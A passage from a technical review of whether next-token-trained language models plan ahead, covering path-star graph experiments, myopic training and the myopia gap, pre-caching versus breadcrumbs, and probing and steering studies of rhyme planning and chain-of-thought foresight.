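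Trainin and colleagues also trained diffusion models, which start from a masked answer and can fill in its tokens in any order. These needed far fewer graphs because they filled in the path backwards from the goal. The researchers point out that working backwards avoids the lookahead problem instead of solving it.

### How many steps models can look ahead

The number of steps makes a sharp difference. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained models to name only the first node on the path, which rules out the Clever Hans cheat. They define depth as the number of nodes on an arm after the start, so the small graph with the goal 8 has a depth of 3.

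A small transformer trained from scratch learned the task perfectly at depth 3 with two to five arms, but it stayed at chance at depth 4. Making it wider or adding layers and attention heads didn't help. The shortest paths in Bachmann and Nagarajan's original experiments have five nodes including the start, which is depth 4, so those experiments began just beyond the depth at which this kind of model succeeds.

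Pretrained models solved slightly deeper graphs. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o solved some graphs of depth 5 but did no better than chance at depth 6. GPT-4o had only 100 training graphs for each shape, so more data might have let it solve deeper ones. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune, beat chance up to depth 7 with solved examples in the prompt and written reasoning switched off.

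The models are limited mainly by what they discover in training. After fine-tuning on graphs of depth 5, the best models also scored above chance on graphs up to depth 8, but they learned nothing useful when trained directly on those deeper graphs. Xu and colleagues contrast this with work by Abulhair Saparov and others, in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead by training on a mixture of shallow and deep problems. This supports Frydenlund's view that easier versions of a problem matter more than the training objective.

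Writing out the steps removes most of the difficulty. When Xu and colleagues trained models to trace the path back in writing before answering, the models solved graphs of depth 20 after only 20 training updates. The training is still next-token prediction with teacher forcing, but each token now requires one short step.

### Running the test on an existing model

For a developer who wants to test a finished model, the first node is the informative part of the answer. Because models with fewer arms to choose from guess right more often, Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score. For *d* arms it is

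$$\text{skill}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/d}{1-1/d}$$

A skill of 0 means the model is as accurate as random guessing, and 1 means it is always right. An accuracy of 70 percent gives a skill of 0.4 with two arms and 0.67 with ten.

The graphs should have a depth of at least 3. At depth 2, the first step is the node next to the goal, so one lookup finds it. All arms should have the same length, and every graph should have new random labels and a new edge order, or the model may find the answer without tracing the path. The test should also use many graphs, because a model that guesses on 100 two-arm graphs will often score between 40 and 60 percent.

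Testing the model without written reasoning and then with it distinguishes what it can work out internally from what it can do in normal use. If it fails only without reasoning, it may be adequate for a product that lets it reason. If it fails both times, the tester can supply the correct first node and see whether the model completes the path. If it does, the problem is the first choice. If it doesn't, the model may be misreading the graph.

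A good score is weaker evidence of planning than it might seem. Frydenlund advises against using the task to compare planning methods, because small changes to the setup can determine whether a model learns it. Results from a single graph shape or a single training run are especially unreliable.

### When the graph is stored in the weights

In all of these experiments the graph was in the prompt. The result is very different when a model instead learns one fixed graph during training and stores it in its parameters. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers and Mamba models on a single large path-star graph. The training examples were single edges, which together covered the whole graph, and complete paths to some of the goals. The prompt for a path gave only the goal. They then tested the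 models on goals whose paths had never appeared in training, although every edge on those paths had.

The models succeeded on paths of 6 to 10 steps. In the hardest version, the path examples trained only the first step, so the models had no later tokens to learn from. All paths also had the same length, so there were no easier examples to learn from. After training on 75 percent of the paths in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the models predicted the first step of the remaining paths with up to 100 percent accuracy. According to the |*C*|^*l* argument, this should have been practically impossible.

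The explanation seems to be that the models compare vectors instead of carrying out a chain of lookups. Tokens for nodes on the same arm had similar vectors. Suppose that 5, 1 and 8 are on one arm and have vectors close to (1, 0), while 3, 9 and 4 are on another and have vectors close to (0, 1). To find the first step towards 8, the model only has to compare the vector for 8 with those for 5 and 3, and 5 is closer. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory.

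Two further results support the explanation. When the researchers fixed the token vectors so that training couldn't rearrange them, the models failed to learn the task. The arrangement also formed in models trained only on single edges, and with some fine-tuning these models could predict first steps with high accuracy. An intuitive account is that training pulls the vectors of connected nodes together, so 8 moves close to 1, 1 moves close to 5, and 8 ends up near 5 as well. But a model could also store the edges as a simple table with unrelated vectors, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues found no easy explanation for why the models didn't do so.

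The method can't work in the same way for a graph in the prompt, because the labels change with every example. The nodes 8 and 5 may be on the same arm in one graph and on different arms in the next, and no fixed vectors can capture both. A model may therefore be much better at looking ahead among facts it has learned thoroughly than among facts it has just read. Even for large stored graphs, the training examples had to include each edge in both directions. So far the evidence comes only from artificial tasks.

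### From graphs to sums and stories

Addition has a similar structure. If a model writes sums with four digits, 457 + 542 is 0999 and 457 + 543 is 1000, so changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer, including the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-Mini to add three-digit numbers. It learned from fewer examples with teacherless training than with teacher forcing, and from fewer still when it wrote the digits in reverse order. Teacher forcing slowed learning here, a much milder problem than its failure on path-star graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan also found it harder to say what the cheat would be for this task, though earlier digits of an answer can give some information about later ones.

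Bachmann and Nagarajan's most ambitious suggestion concerns fiction. In their example, Alex and Bob are friends trying to defeat an evil king. Bob suddenly turns on Alex, loses the fight and then reveals that he was a double agent who failed on purpose. To write the betrayal well, an author has to know the later revelation. A teacher-forced model is given the betrayal before it has to predict the revelation, so it could learn to explain past events without learning to plan them. They conjecture that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then improvise explanations for them.

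They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation. Frydenlund calls the conjecture unfounded, or at least extremely limited, because slight changes to the path-star task make it learnable.

Stories are probably easier to learn from than path-star graphs, for two reasons. First, real text ranges from jokes that set up a punchline one sentence ahead to novels that prepare an ending over hundreds of pages, and this variety resembles the mixture of path lengths that helped Frydenlund's models. Second, the loss on stories can probably fall gradually, which the path-star task does not allow. Many different betrayals could suit the same revelation, and even a vague idea of how such stories end would make the next event slightly easier to predict.

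But this doesn't show that models learn to plan long stories well. Frydenlund's methods stopped working on fairly small graphs, and a novel may contain few good examples of the intermediate steps its author took. If the plan never appears in the text, the model has to learn it from its effects on the text.

Evidence from more realistic planning problems is hard to interpret. Trainin and colleagues compared released diffusion models with left-to-right models on Sudoku, on a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, and on planning trips between cities. The diffusion models did better overall on the first two. On trip planning, the diffusion model that was strongest elsewhere did much worse than the others, apparently because the scoring program couldn't read many of its answers. The models also differed in size and training, so we can't tell from these results how much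 of the gap comes from next-token prediction.

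## Measuring how much training makes a model prepare for later tokens

On the path-star task, the later tokens of the answer barely helped models learn to choose the first step. On other tasks, later tokens can help much more. A transformer predicts each token using vectors it computed at earlier positions, so the loss on one token also changes what the model learns to compute at the positions before it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much this effect matters by training models without it. These models failed almost completely on an artificial task that required preparation. On ordinary text, the loss of a small model trained this way was only 0.12 nats per token higher.

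### How a later loss changes earlier computation

In "The dog barked twice", the model predicts "twice" at the position that holds "barked", and its attention layers also use the vectors at "The" and "dog". If changing the vector at "dog" would make "twice" more probable, backpropagation adjusts the parameters that produced that vector. Each position has a target only one token ahead, but training adjusts the computation at "dog" using the losses on both "barked" and "twice".

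To separate these effects, imagine that every position *i* has its own copy of the parameters, $\theta_i$, and that all the copies are equal. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position *j*. The gradient of the total loss (the rate at which it changes with each parameter) is then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The inner sum starts at *j* = *i* because the causal mask prevents a position from affecting earlier predictions. The terms with *i* = *j* train each position to make its own prediction. The terms with *i* < *j* train position *i* to help with later predictions. These terms are why janus describes transformer training as optimizing accuracy over the entire sequence.

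Wu and colleagues found that the gradient from the 'own prediction' terms (*i* = *j*) was consistently larger than the gradient from all the *i* < *j* terms together at saved stages in the training of Pythia-410M, an openly available language model. This was true even though the *i* < *j* terms are far more numerous. A text with 64 predictions has 2,016 of them and only 64 terms with *i* = *j*.

The terms with *i* < *j* have two limits. First, teacher forcing supplies the tokens, so a later loss can change the vectors the model computes at earlier positions but can't reward the model for writing different words there. Second, a later loss that is already close to zero has almost no effect, as happened on the path-star task once models learned the Clever Hans cheat.

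### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

An earlier vector may contain information that helps with later tokens for either of two reasons. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes something at one position that is useless there but useful for later tokens. For example, it might retrieve the Eiffel Tower's location when the next word is almost certainly "is". The other is breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the present token that happen to help later ones too. After "The dogs", a model must encode that the subject is plural to predict "bark", and the same information may help it predict "their" a few words later. Training on the next token alone would be enough to produce that feature.

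A feature that doesn't help with the next token may come from circuit sharing instead of pre-caching. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes this third possibility. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that is useful at some positions may also appear at others where it isn't. For example, a model that has to name a list's most common word after reading the list may keep a tally throughout.

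Rofin and colleagues found signs of both pre-caching and circuit sharing in a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model kept track of some squares that did not affect which moves were legal next. To find out why, they repeated the training run exactly, split each update into its sources and measured how far each part moved the model towards its final representation of the board. For these squares, the effect of the immediate prediction was indistinguishable from zero. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both had positive effects, and the estimate for sharing was higher. The proportions are uncertain because they come from a single training run.

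### Cutting the terms

Myopic training removes every term with *i* < *j* from the gradient. In the version that Wu and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. The network processes the correct text as usual, and each position reads the vectors at earlier positions.
2. During backpropagation, the program treats those earlier vectors as constants. The loss on "twice" can change how the model reads the vector at "dog", but not how it computes that vector.
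3. The update therefore trains each position only on its own prediction and on making use of whatever earlier positions happen to contain.

The model can still use the whole prefix, but it has no incentive to prepare anything for later. Formally, the parameters $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if no other parameters would predict better at the current position when $\tilde\theta$ has computed everything before it:

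$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

The last argument stands for the parameters at position *i* and the others for those at earlier positions. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best model of any kind:

$$\text{myopia gap}=\min_{\tilde\theta\ \text{myopic}}\ell(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta)-\min_{\theta}\ell(\theta,\dots,\theta)$$

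A gap near zero means breadcrumbs are enough for nearly the best possible performance, but an ordinary model may still pre-cache. Suppose pre-caching raises the average loss by 0.50 nats by taking capacity away from present predictions, and lowers it by 0.55 nats by improving later ones. The gap would be only 0.05 nats, even though the model used considerable capacity to prepare for later tokens.

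Wu and colleagues therefore also define the local myopia bonus, which measures what a particular model gives up. It takes a trained model with parameters $\theta^*$, leaves that model's earlier vectors as they are, and asks how much better another set of parameters could predict from them:

$$\text{local myopia bonus}=\max_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*)-\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*,\theta)\Big)$$

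Both definitions refer to the best possible parameters, which training may not find. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training converges to a myopic solution, but their proof assumes, among other things, a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. The experiments compare models trained with each method on the same amount of data. If myopic training also learns more slowly, part of the measured gap comes from that and would shrink with longer training.

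### A task that requires preparation

For the artificial task, Wu and colleagues drew a random number $x_n$ from a standard normal distribution at each position, along with a switch $z_n$ that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The model has to output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the model only has to copy the current number. When it is on, the answer is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers $x$. The model never needs the sine for $x_n$ at position *n*.

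The transformers had only two layers. With pre-caching, the task is easy for them because the first layer computes one sine at each position and the second adds up the ten earlier sines. Without it, the second layer has to compute the whole sum from ten raw numbers at once, which is much harder for a network of this size.

The table gives the error after training on 30 million sequences, measured as the Huber loss divided by *p*. The Huber loss is similar to squared error but less sensitive to large mistakes. It is divided by *p* because the sum is needed only in that share of cases. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

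| *p* | Ordinary training | Myopic training | Myopic error divided by ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 | about 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 | about 61 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 | about 340 |
| 1.0 | 0.0074 | 1.26 | about 170 |

At *p* = 1, the myopic model did no better than one that always outputs zero.

More surprisingly, the ordinary model still learned to compute the sines in advance when *p* = 0.01, even though about 90 percent of them are never used because the switch stays off for the next ten positions (0.99^10 is about 0.90). Wu and colleagues confirmed this by predicting the sine for $x_n$ from the model's vector at position *n* with a linear formula, which can't compute a sine itself.

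Rofin and colleagues found a similar failure in a task with tokens. The model reads ten random tokens, then has to name a token that most often came right after "A". One attention layer can mark the tokens that follow an "A", and a second can count the marked ones, but the marks are useless until the model has to answer. Ordinary models got 99 percent of first answers right, and myopic models got 76 percent. When the task was to name the most common token, which one attention layer can do, the myopic models were also perfect. So how much myopic training hurts accuracy seems to depend on whether a task needs a chain of steps across positions.

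### Multiplication and useless zeros

Wu and colleagues also trained models with the GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. To make this easier, they wrote the digits in reverse and added zeros so that all inputs had the same length. For example, 73 × 45 = 3285 could appear as 3700 * 5400 = 58230000. Ordinary models were more accurate than myopic ones.

They then trained models on numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. The extra zeros contain no information but give the model more positions at which to compute. Ordinary models were more accurate with the longer padding, while myopic models were substantially less accurate.

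Wu and colleagues attribute this to pre-caching: an ordinary model can learn to work on the product while it reads the zeros. Myopic training doesn't encourage this, since predicting another zero takes no work, and a longer input makes it harder for the model to find the digits that matter. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to use otherwise empty positions, though it doesn't show exactly what the model computes there.

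### The gap on ordinary text

For ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. They also trained a myopic model of the same size on the same data, along with two models for comparison.

| Model | Loss, nats per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| New model that reads the ordinary model's earlier vectors | 3.26 |
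| Model that can't read earlier positions | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 3.40 − 3.28 = 0.12 nats. Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model gets 94 percent of that benefit without any training to prepare for later tokens. The third row gives the local myopia bonus. The ordinary model supplied the past, so the new model only had to predict the next token, which lowered its loss by just 0.02 nats. The ordinary model therefore seems to give up little accuracy on the next token to help later predictions.

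Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models. That is a reasonable conclusion from the comparison with the model that can't see the past, but that model is a very weak baseline. A gap of 0.12 nats is large for language modelling, since it raises perplexity by 13 percent. When Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary transformers for *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, going from 379 million to 831 million parameters lowered the loss by 0.11 nats. Their data were different, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that losing pre-caching could raise the loss about as much as halving the model's size.

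The gap between the myopic model and the ordinary one also depends on the position in the text. On a sample from a collection of books, the myopic model did better at the first few positions, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but it soon fell behind as the amount of earlier text grew. Training on 64-token passages can't show whether a model prepares for tokens hundreds of positions later, so the gap may well be larger for long documents.

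The gap is also an average over tokens, so it can be small even when the effect on a few tokens is large. An extra 2.4 nats on every twentieth token, with no change on the others, would produce the same gap of 0.12 nats.

### Larger models

To see whether the gap changes with model size, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They started from the released models, which had already gone through ordinary pretraining, because training the larger ones from scratch would have required far more data. They fine-tuned each model on 10 million passages of 64 tokens, once with ordinary training and once with myopic training. The gap in loss grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards.

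This is the main evidence that larger models rely more on pre-caching, and it has two weaknesses. First, a fine-tuned model starts with the pre-cached features it learned in pretraining, and myopic training may not remove them all, so the gap could be larger for models trained myopically from the start. Second, the 70-million-parameter model processed 512 passages per update and the 2.8-billion-parameter model only 64, so the larger model went through eight times as many updates. The additional myopic updates could have done more damage to its pre-cached features, which would account for part of the trend.

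As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger-scale version of this test. The size of the myopia gap in current frontier models is therefore unknown, and extending the Pythia trend to them would be a guess. The size matters for proposals to use myopic training for safety, because the gap is the accuracy that developers would give up.

Rofin and colleagues repeated the test on a four-layer model, much smaller than GPT-2, that they trained on 64-token extracts from simple children's stories. Its loss was 2.53 nats with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap for GPT-2.

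A difference in method may explain part of this. An attention layer multiplies each earlier vector by learned weights. In Wu and colleagues' version, later losses can still train these weights. Rofin and colleagues describe cutting the gradient after this multiplication, so the weights are trained only through each position's attention to itself. Their myopic model may therefore have been worse at using earlier tokens, in addition to not being trained to prepare for later ones. The texts and the length of training also differed, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable.

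Some abilities needed little pre-caching in the small model. Information about parts of speech and grammatical relations was about as easy to extract from the myopic models as from the ordinary ones. Pre-caching contributed more to a feature that tracked an extract's position in the original story.

### Do the two jobs compete?

Monea and colleagues kept all the terms in the gradient and instead added a second position after every token. The model stores information for later at the first position and predicts the next token at the second, whose vectors it discards after 64 tokens. They also used larger models and longer texts, training models with 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters from scratch on sequences of 4,096 tokens.

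The new design lowered the loss by 0.042 nats in the smallest model and 0.068 in the largest. But the second position also lets the model do more computation, so Monea and colleagues tested a variant that had the same extra position but didn't separate the jobs. The full design's loss was only about 0.02 nats lower than this variant's, and the difference was nearly the same at all five model sizes. The benefit therefore seems to grow with size mostly because of the additional computation.

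These results suggest that predicting the next token and preparing for later ones interfere slightly with each other, which fits the small local myopia bonus in GPT-2. They don't measure how much models benefit from preparation, because none of these models was prevented from preparing.

### Pre-caching in a finished model

Retraining a large model to measure pre-caching is expensive, so Rofin and colleagues also looked for signs of it in Gemma 2, an existing model with 2 billion parameters. They used a tool that breaks the model's vectors down into thousands of features. For each feature, they removed it at one position and measured how much the probabilities of the following tokens changed. Let $d_1$ be the change in the prediction of the next token and $d_2, d_3, \dots$ the changes in later predictions. Their score is

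$$Q=\frac{d_2+d_3+\cdots}{d_1}$$

A high score means the feature mostly affects later tokens, as a pre-cached feature would. Many of the highest-scoring features concerned code, such as class and method definitions. This makes sense, since the opening of a code block affects much of what follows. But many of the lowest-scoring features also concerned code, so code doesn't simply involve more pre-caching than other text.

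Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear formula to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the model's current vector. The formula relied less on features with high scores than on the others. It should have relied on them most if pre-caching were the main reason the vector can be used to predict later tokens. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

It is strong evidence only about what a linear formula can predict a few tokens ahead. A stored feature can be very useful later even if it doesn't make any particular token predictable now. In the sine task, for example, no single stored sine determines a later answer, because the answer also depends on nine other numbers and the switch. Pre-caching of that kind would not improve the linear formula's predictions much, even if the model depended on it.

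## Looking for plans inside trained models

Comparing losses shows how much a model gains by preparing for later tokens, but not what it prepares. Researchers have to look at the model's internal vectors to find out whether it has selected a later word before writing the words that lead up to it. They have found clear cases of this when the later word is one or two tokens away, and some models also plan the rhyme at the end of a line of verse. They have found much less evidence of planning in long written reasoning.

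### Reading a vector and changing it

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from another model's vectors. The simplest kind takes the vector **h** at one position and computes

$$\text{softmax}(W\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b})$$

where training sets the numbers in *W* and **b**. If the probe can predict the token that the model will write eight places later, the vector contains information about that token.

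The model may not use this information, though. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model needs no plan because each number follows from the last.

An intervention changes a vector inside the model and lets the model continue generating text. In activation patching, researchers replace the vector with one from a run on a different prompt. In steering, they add a vector that represents some property, such as a different rhyme. If a change at the end of one line of a poem changes the last word of the next line, then something at that position affects the choice of word. If the words in between also change to suit the new ending, the model is using a plan. A probe can't show either, because it doesn't change the model's output.

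### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known intervention study is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. To check, they built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognizable concept. They then traced which features had led to "rabbit". Important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "it" that ended the first line activated features for its sound, which in turn activated features for two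 candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

They tested this by changing those features in the original model:

- When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model switched to "habit" and changed the words before it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had been promoting "like", which set up the comparison with a rabbit.
- When they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", the model tended to end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme.
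- The same change at other tokens had no effect.

They also added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70 percent of the time. After a first line about the silver moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" for "green" and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" for "rabbit". The model rewrote the whole line to reach the new ending, which is strong evidence that it can use a plan.

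It is less clear how often the model forms a plan by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tool may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. They present their case studies as proof that a mechanism exists. They also report that the tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

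### A two-part definition and a test with articles

Hanna and Ameisen turned these findings into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to write that word or concept, at least two tokens later.
2. **Backward planning.** The representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to it.

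The second condition rules out simple pre-caching. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" for later use, but this representation does not influence the next word, "is".

The English articles "a" and "an" provide a simple test of both conditions. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should be followed by "an", because the noun will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen gave 458 descriptions of professions and objects to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The right article was "a" in 77 percent of cases, so a model could score fairly well by always choosing it, as the two smallest models did. Performance on "an" improved steadily with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose it in more than 80 percent of the cases where it was correct.

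The small models failed even though they could work out the answer. In a related test, a prompt described five dogs, four of which left, and the model had to continue from "Now there". Small models got the number right but wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that represented the planned noun before the model wrote the article. When they set these features to zero, the models became less likely to write "an" in cases they had got right. Multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong. Boosting the features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. When these models missed an "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they got it right. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

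Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature simply makes "an" more likely because the two words often appear together. When they boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, so much of the influence must pass through other features, such as ones that promote a particular article. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, but planning features also mattered for "is 1 dog left", which is harder to explain that way.

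This is good evidence of planning, but only over the shortest distance the definition allows. The result also depends on the language. In a Spanish version with *el* and *la*, the models chose *la* in at most 60 percent of the cases that required it. Changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because the models had few of them.

### Why the same models hardly plan their couplets

Hanna and Ameisen also gave the Qwen-3 models the opening lines of 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60 percent of the time, or about 80 percent if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. For instance, after "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit".

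Internally, the larger models worked quite differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They began the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending activated and directed attention back to the end of the first line. The models then copied the rhyme sound forward and searched for a matching word.

To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and put in another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then used the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which meets the first condition. The words before the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling alone would cause.

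But the changed words in a line do not necessarily help the model reach the new ending. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the changed line, then steered the model towards the new rhyme after each. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases. The changed words had not made it easier to reach, so the second condition was not met.

A few couplets did show planning over short phrases. Some features represented a specific word such as "night" a few tokens before it appeared, typically in a phrase like "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated the "night" feature in a children's story, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". Even in the largest model, though, only about 10 percent of outputs contained the target word, made sense and had preceding words adapted to fit it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude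 that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at 14 billion parameters.

### A simpler test on 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 openly available models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and needed no replacement model. To steer from one rhyme to another, they took the average vector at the end of first lines with each rhyme and computed

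$$\mathbf{s}=1.5\,\big(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{new rhyme}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{old rhyme}}\big)$$

Maar and colleagues then added **s** at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. In nearly all the models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed. For example, Gemma2 9B followed a first line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

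The test for backward planning, called regeneration, removes the first line and the last word of the second, then has the model fill in the missing word. If the second line had been building towards a rhyme, the model should often restore the rhyme without seeing the first line. All 23 models did so more often than chance. The rates were similar for steered lines, where the word had to match the new rhyme.

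Maar and colleagues got the same result in a test with questions. When they steered the models at the question mark from an answer such as "eye" towards one such as "heart", the models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. They conclude that planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters but weaker in small ones.

That conclusion seems too strong for the rhymes. The last word of the first line was the only position where steering worked in every model, typically in the lower layers, where the vector probably still represents the word itself. Changing it there is much like editing the prompt. If "wing" becomes something like "night", any model that can rhyme will favor words that rhyme with "night". It may also write about things associated with night, which would make a word like "light" easy to restore even if the model never planned for it.

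Steering at the line break is more informative, since the rhyme word is not there and any information about it must have come from an earlier position. This had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) seem to carry the rhyme to later tokens. Changing only these two heads reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the effect of steering in the four couplets that Maar and colleagues examined.

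The effect also appeared in the base versions of both models, before instruction tuning. This matters for judging next-token prediction, because Claude 3.5 Haiku had gone through later stages of training that could have taught it to plan. The Gemma results suggest that pretraining alone can teach a model to plan.

### Where probes and interventions disagree

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both kinds of test on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the last word of a couplet's second line, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. As a control, they trained probes to predict eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. The control probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so models don't carry this kind of information about every later token.

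For each model, Ma and Rui measured how much more accurate the probe was at the line break than at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, this difference rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. It was also clear in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but not in those with up to 8 billion parameters. Judging from the probes alone, models in all three families seem to start planning at the line break once they are large enough.

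The patching results were very different. Ma and Rui replaced the model's vectors in all layers with those from a prompt that had another rhyme, and the table shows how often the model then switched to that rhyme.

| Model | Patch at the last word, percent | Patch at the line break, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
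| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3 27B used the information at the line break. A probe also found rhyme information there in Gemma-3 12B, but patching never changed that model's rhyme in 100 samples. In the 12B model, the vector at the line break probably picks up the rhyme by attending to the previous word, while later tokens get the rhyme directly from that word and don't use the copy. In the 27B model, the influence moves from the word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads account for most of this transfer.

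Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the contrast between 67 percent and almost nothing is too large for the small sample to explain. The other models could still have a plan despite their low figures, because they could store the rhyme at the last word of the first line and use it throughout the second. The patching experiment scored only the final rhyme, so it tests forward planning but not whether Gemma-3 27B adapted the earlier words to fit that rhyme.

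Hanna and Ameisen found a similar disagreement outside poetry. They asked models to continue a children's story with a sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted fairly well which of four common animals would appear. But when they replaced all the vectors at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the models they tested switched to that animal less than 10 percent of the time and usually kept the original one. The models could presumably still arrive at the original animal from the rest of the prompt, which was unchanged. There was little sign of backward planning either, since the phrases before the animal, such as "a small, curious", would also have suited many other animals.

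### Foresight in written reasoning

A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, can run to thousands of tokens, which gives the model far more to plan than a line of verse. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model as each reasoned through 12 kinds of task. They had trained the smaller model on these tasks with reinforcement learning to make its reasoning short and decisive. For both models, they trained probes to predict the final answer, each of the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning from the vector at each token.

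In one task, the models had to determine whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence, counting in writing as they went. The whole sequence was in the prompt from the start, but the probe stayed at chance, giving the right answer a probability of about 0.5, even with one digit left to count and the answer only one step away. After the models counted the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 for the smaller model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B.

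This task is an extreme case, because a partial count doesn't indicate whether the total will be even. Without written reasoning, the models' answers were close to random, so there was no early answer for the probes to detect. The result shows that the models relied on the written steps to compute the answer. They could still have selected the method in advance. The probes did predict upcoming tokens unusually far ahead on this task, but that may only reflect the regular pattern of counting, as with the model that writes even numbers.

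On most tasks, the probe's accuracy fell quickly as it predicted further ahead. For the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens. Accuracy then declined, especially on knowledge questions, and it was much lower throughout for Qwen3-32B. Some of this decline would occur even if a model had a firm plan, because the same step can be worded in many ways and sampling picks among them at random.

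The probes were also poor at predicting how long the reasoning would be. Their predictions were unreliable on a task about whether two points lie on the same loop, where the length depends on the path between the points. They did well on the counting task, but there the length follows the length of the input.

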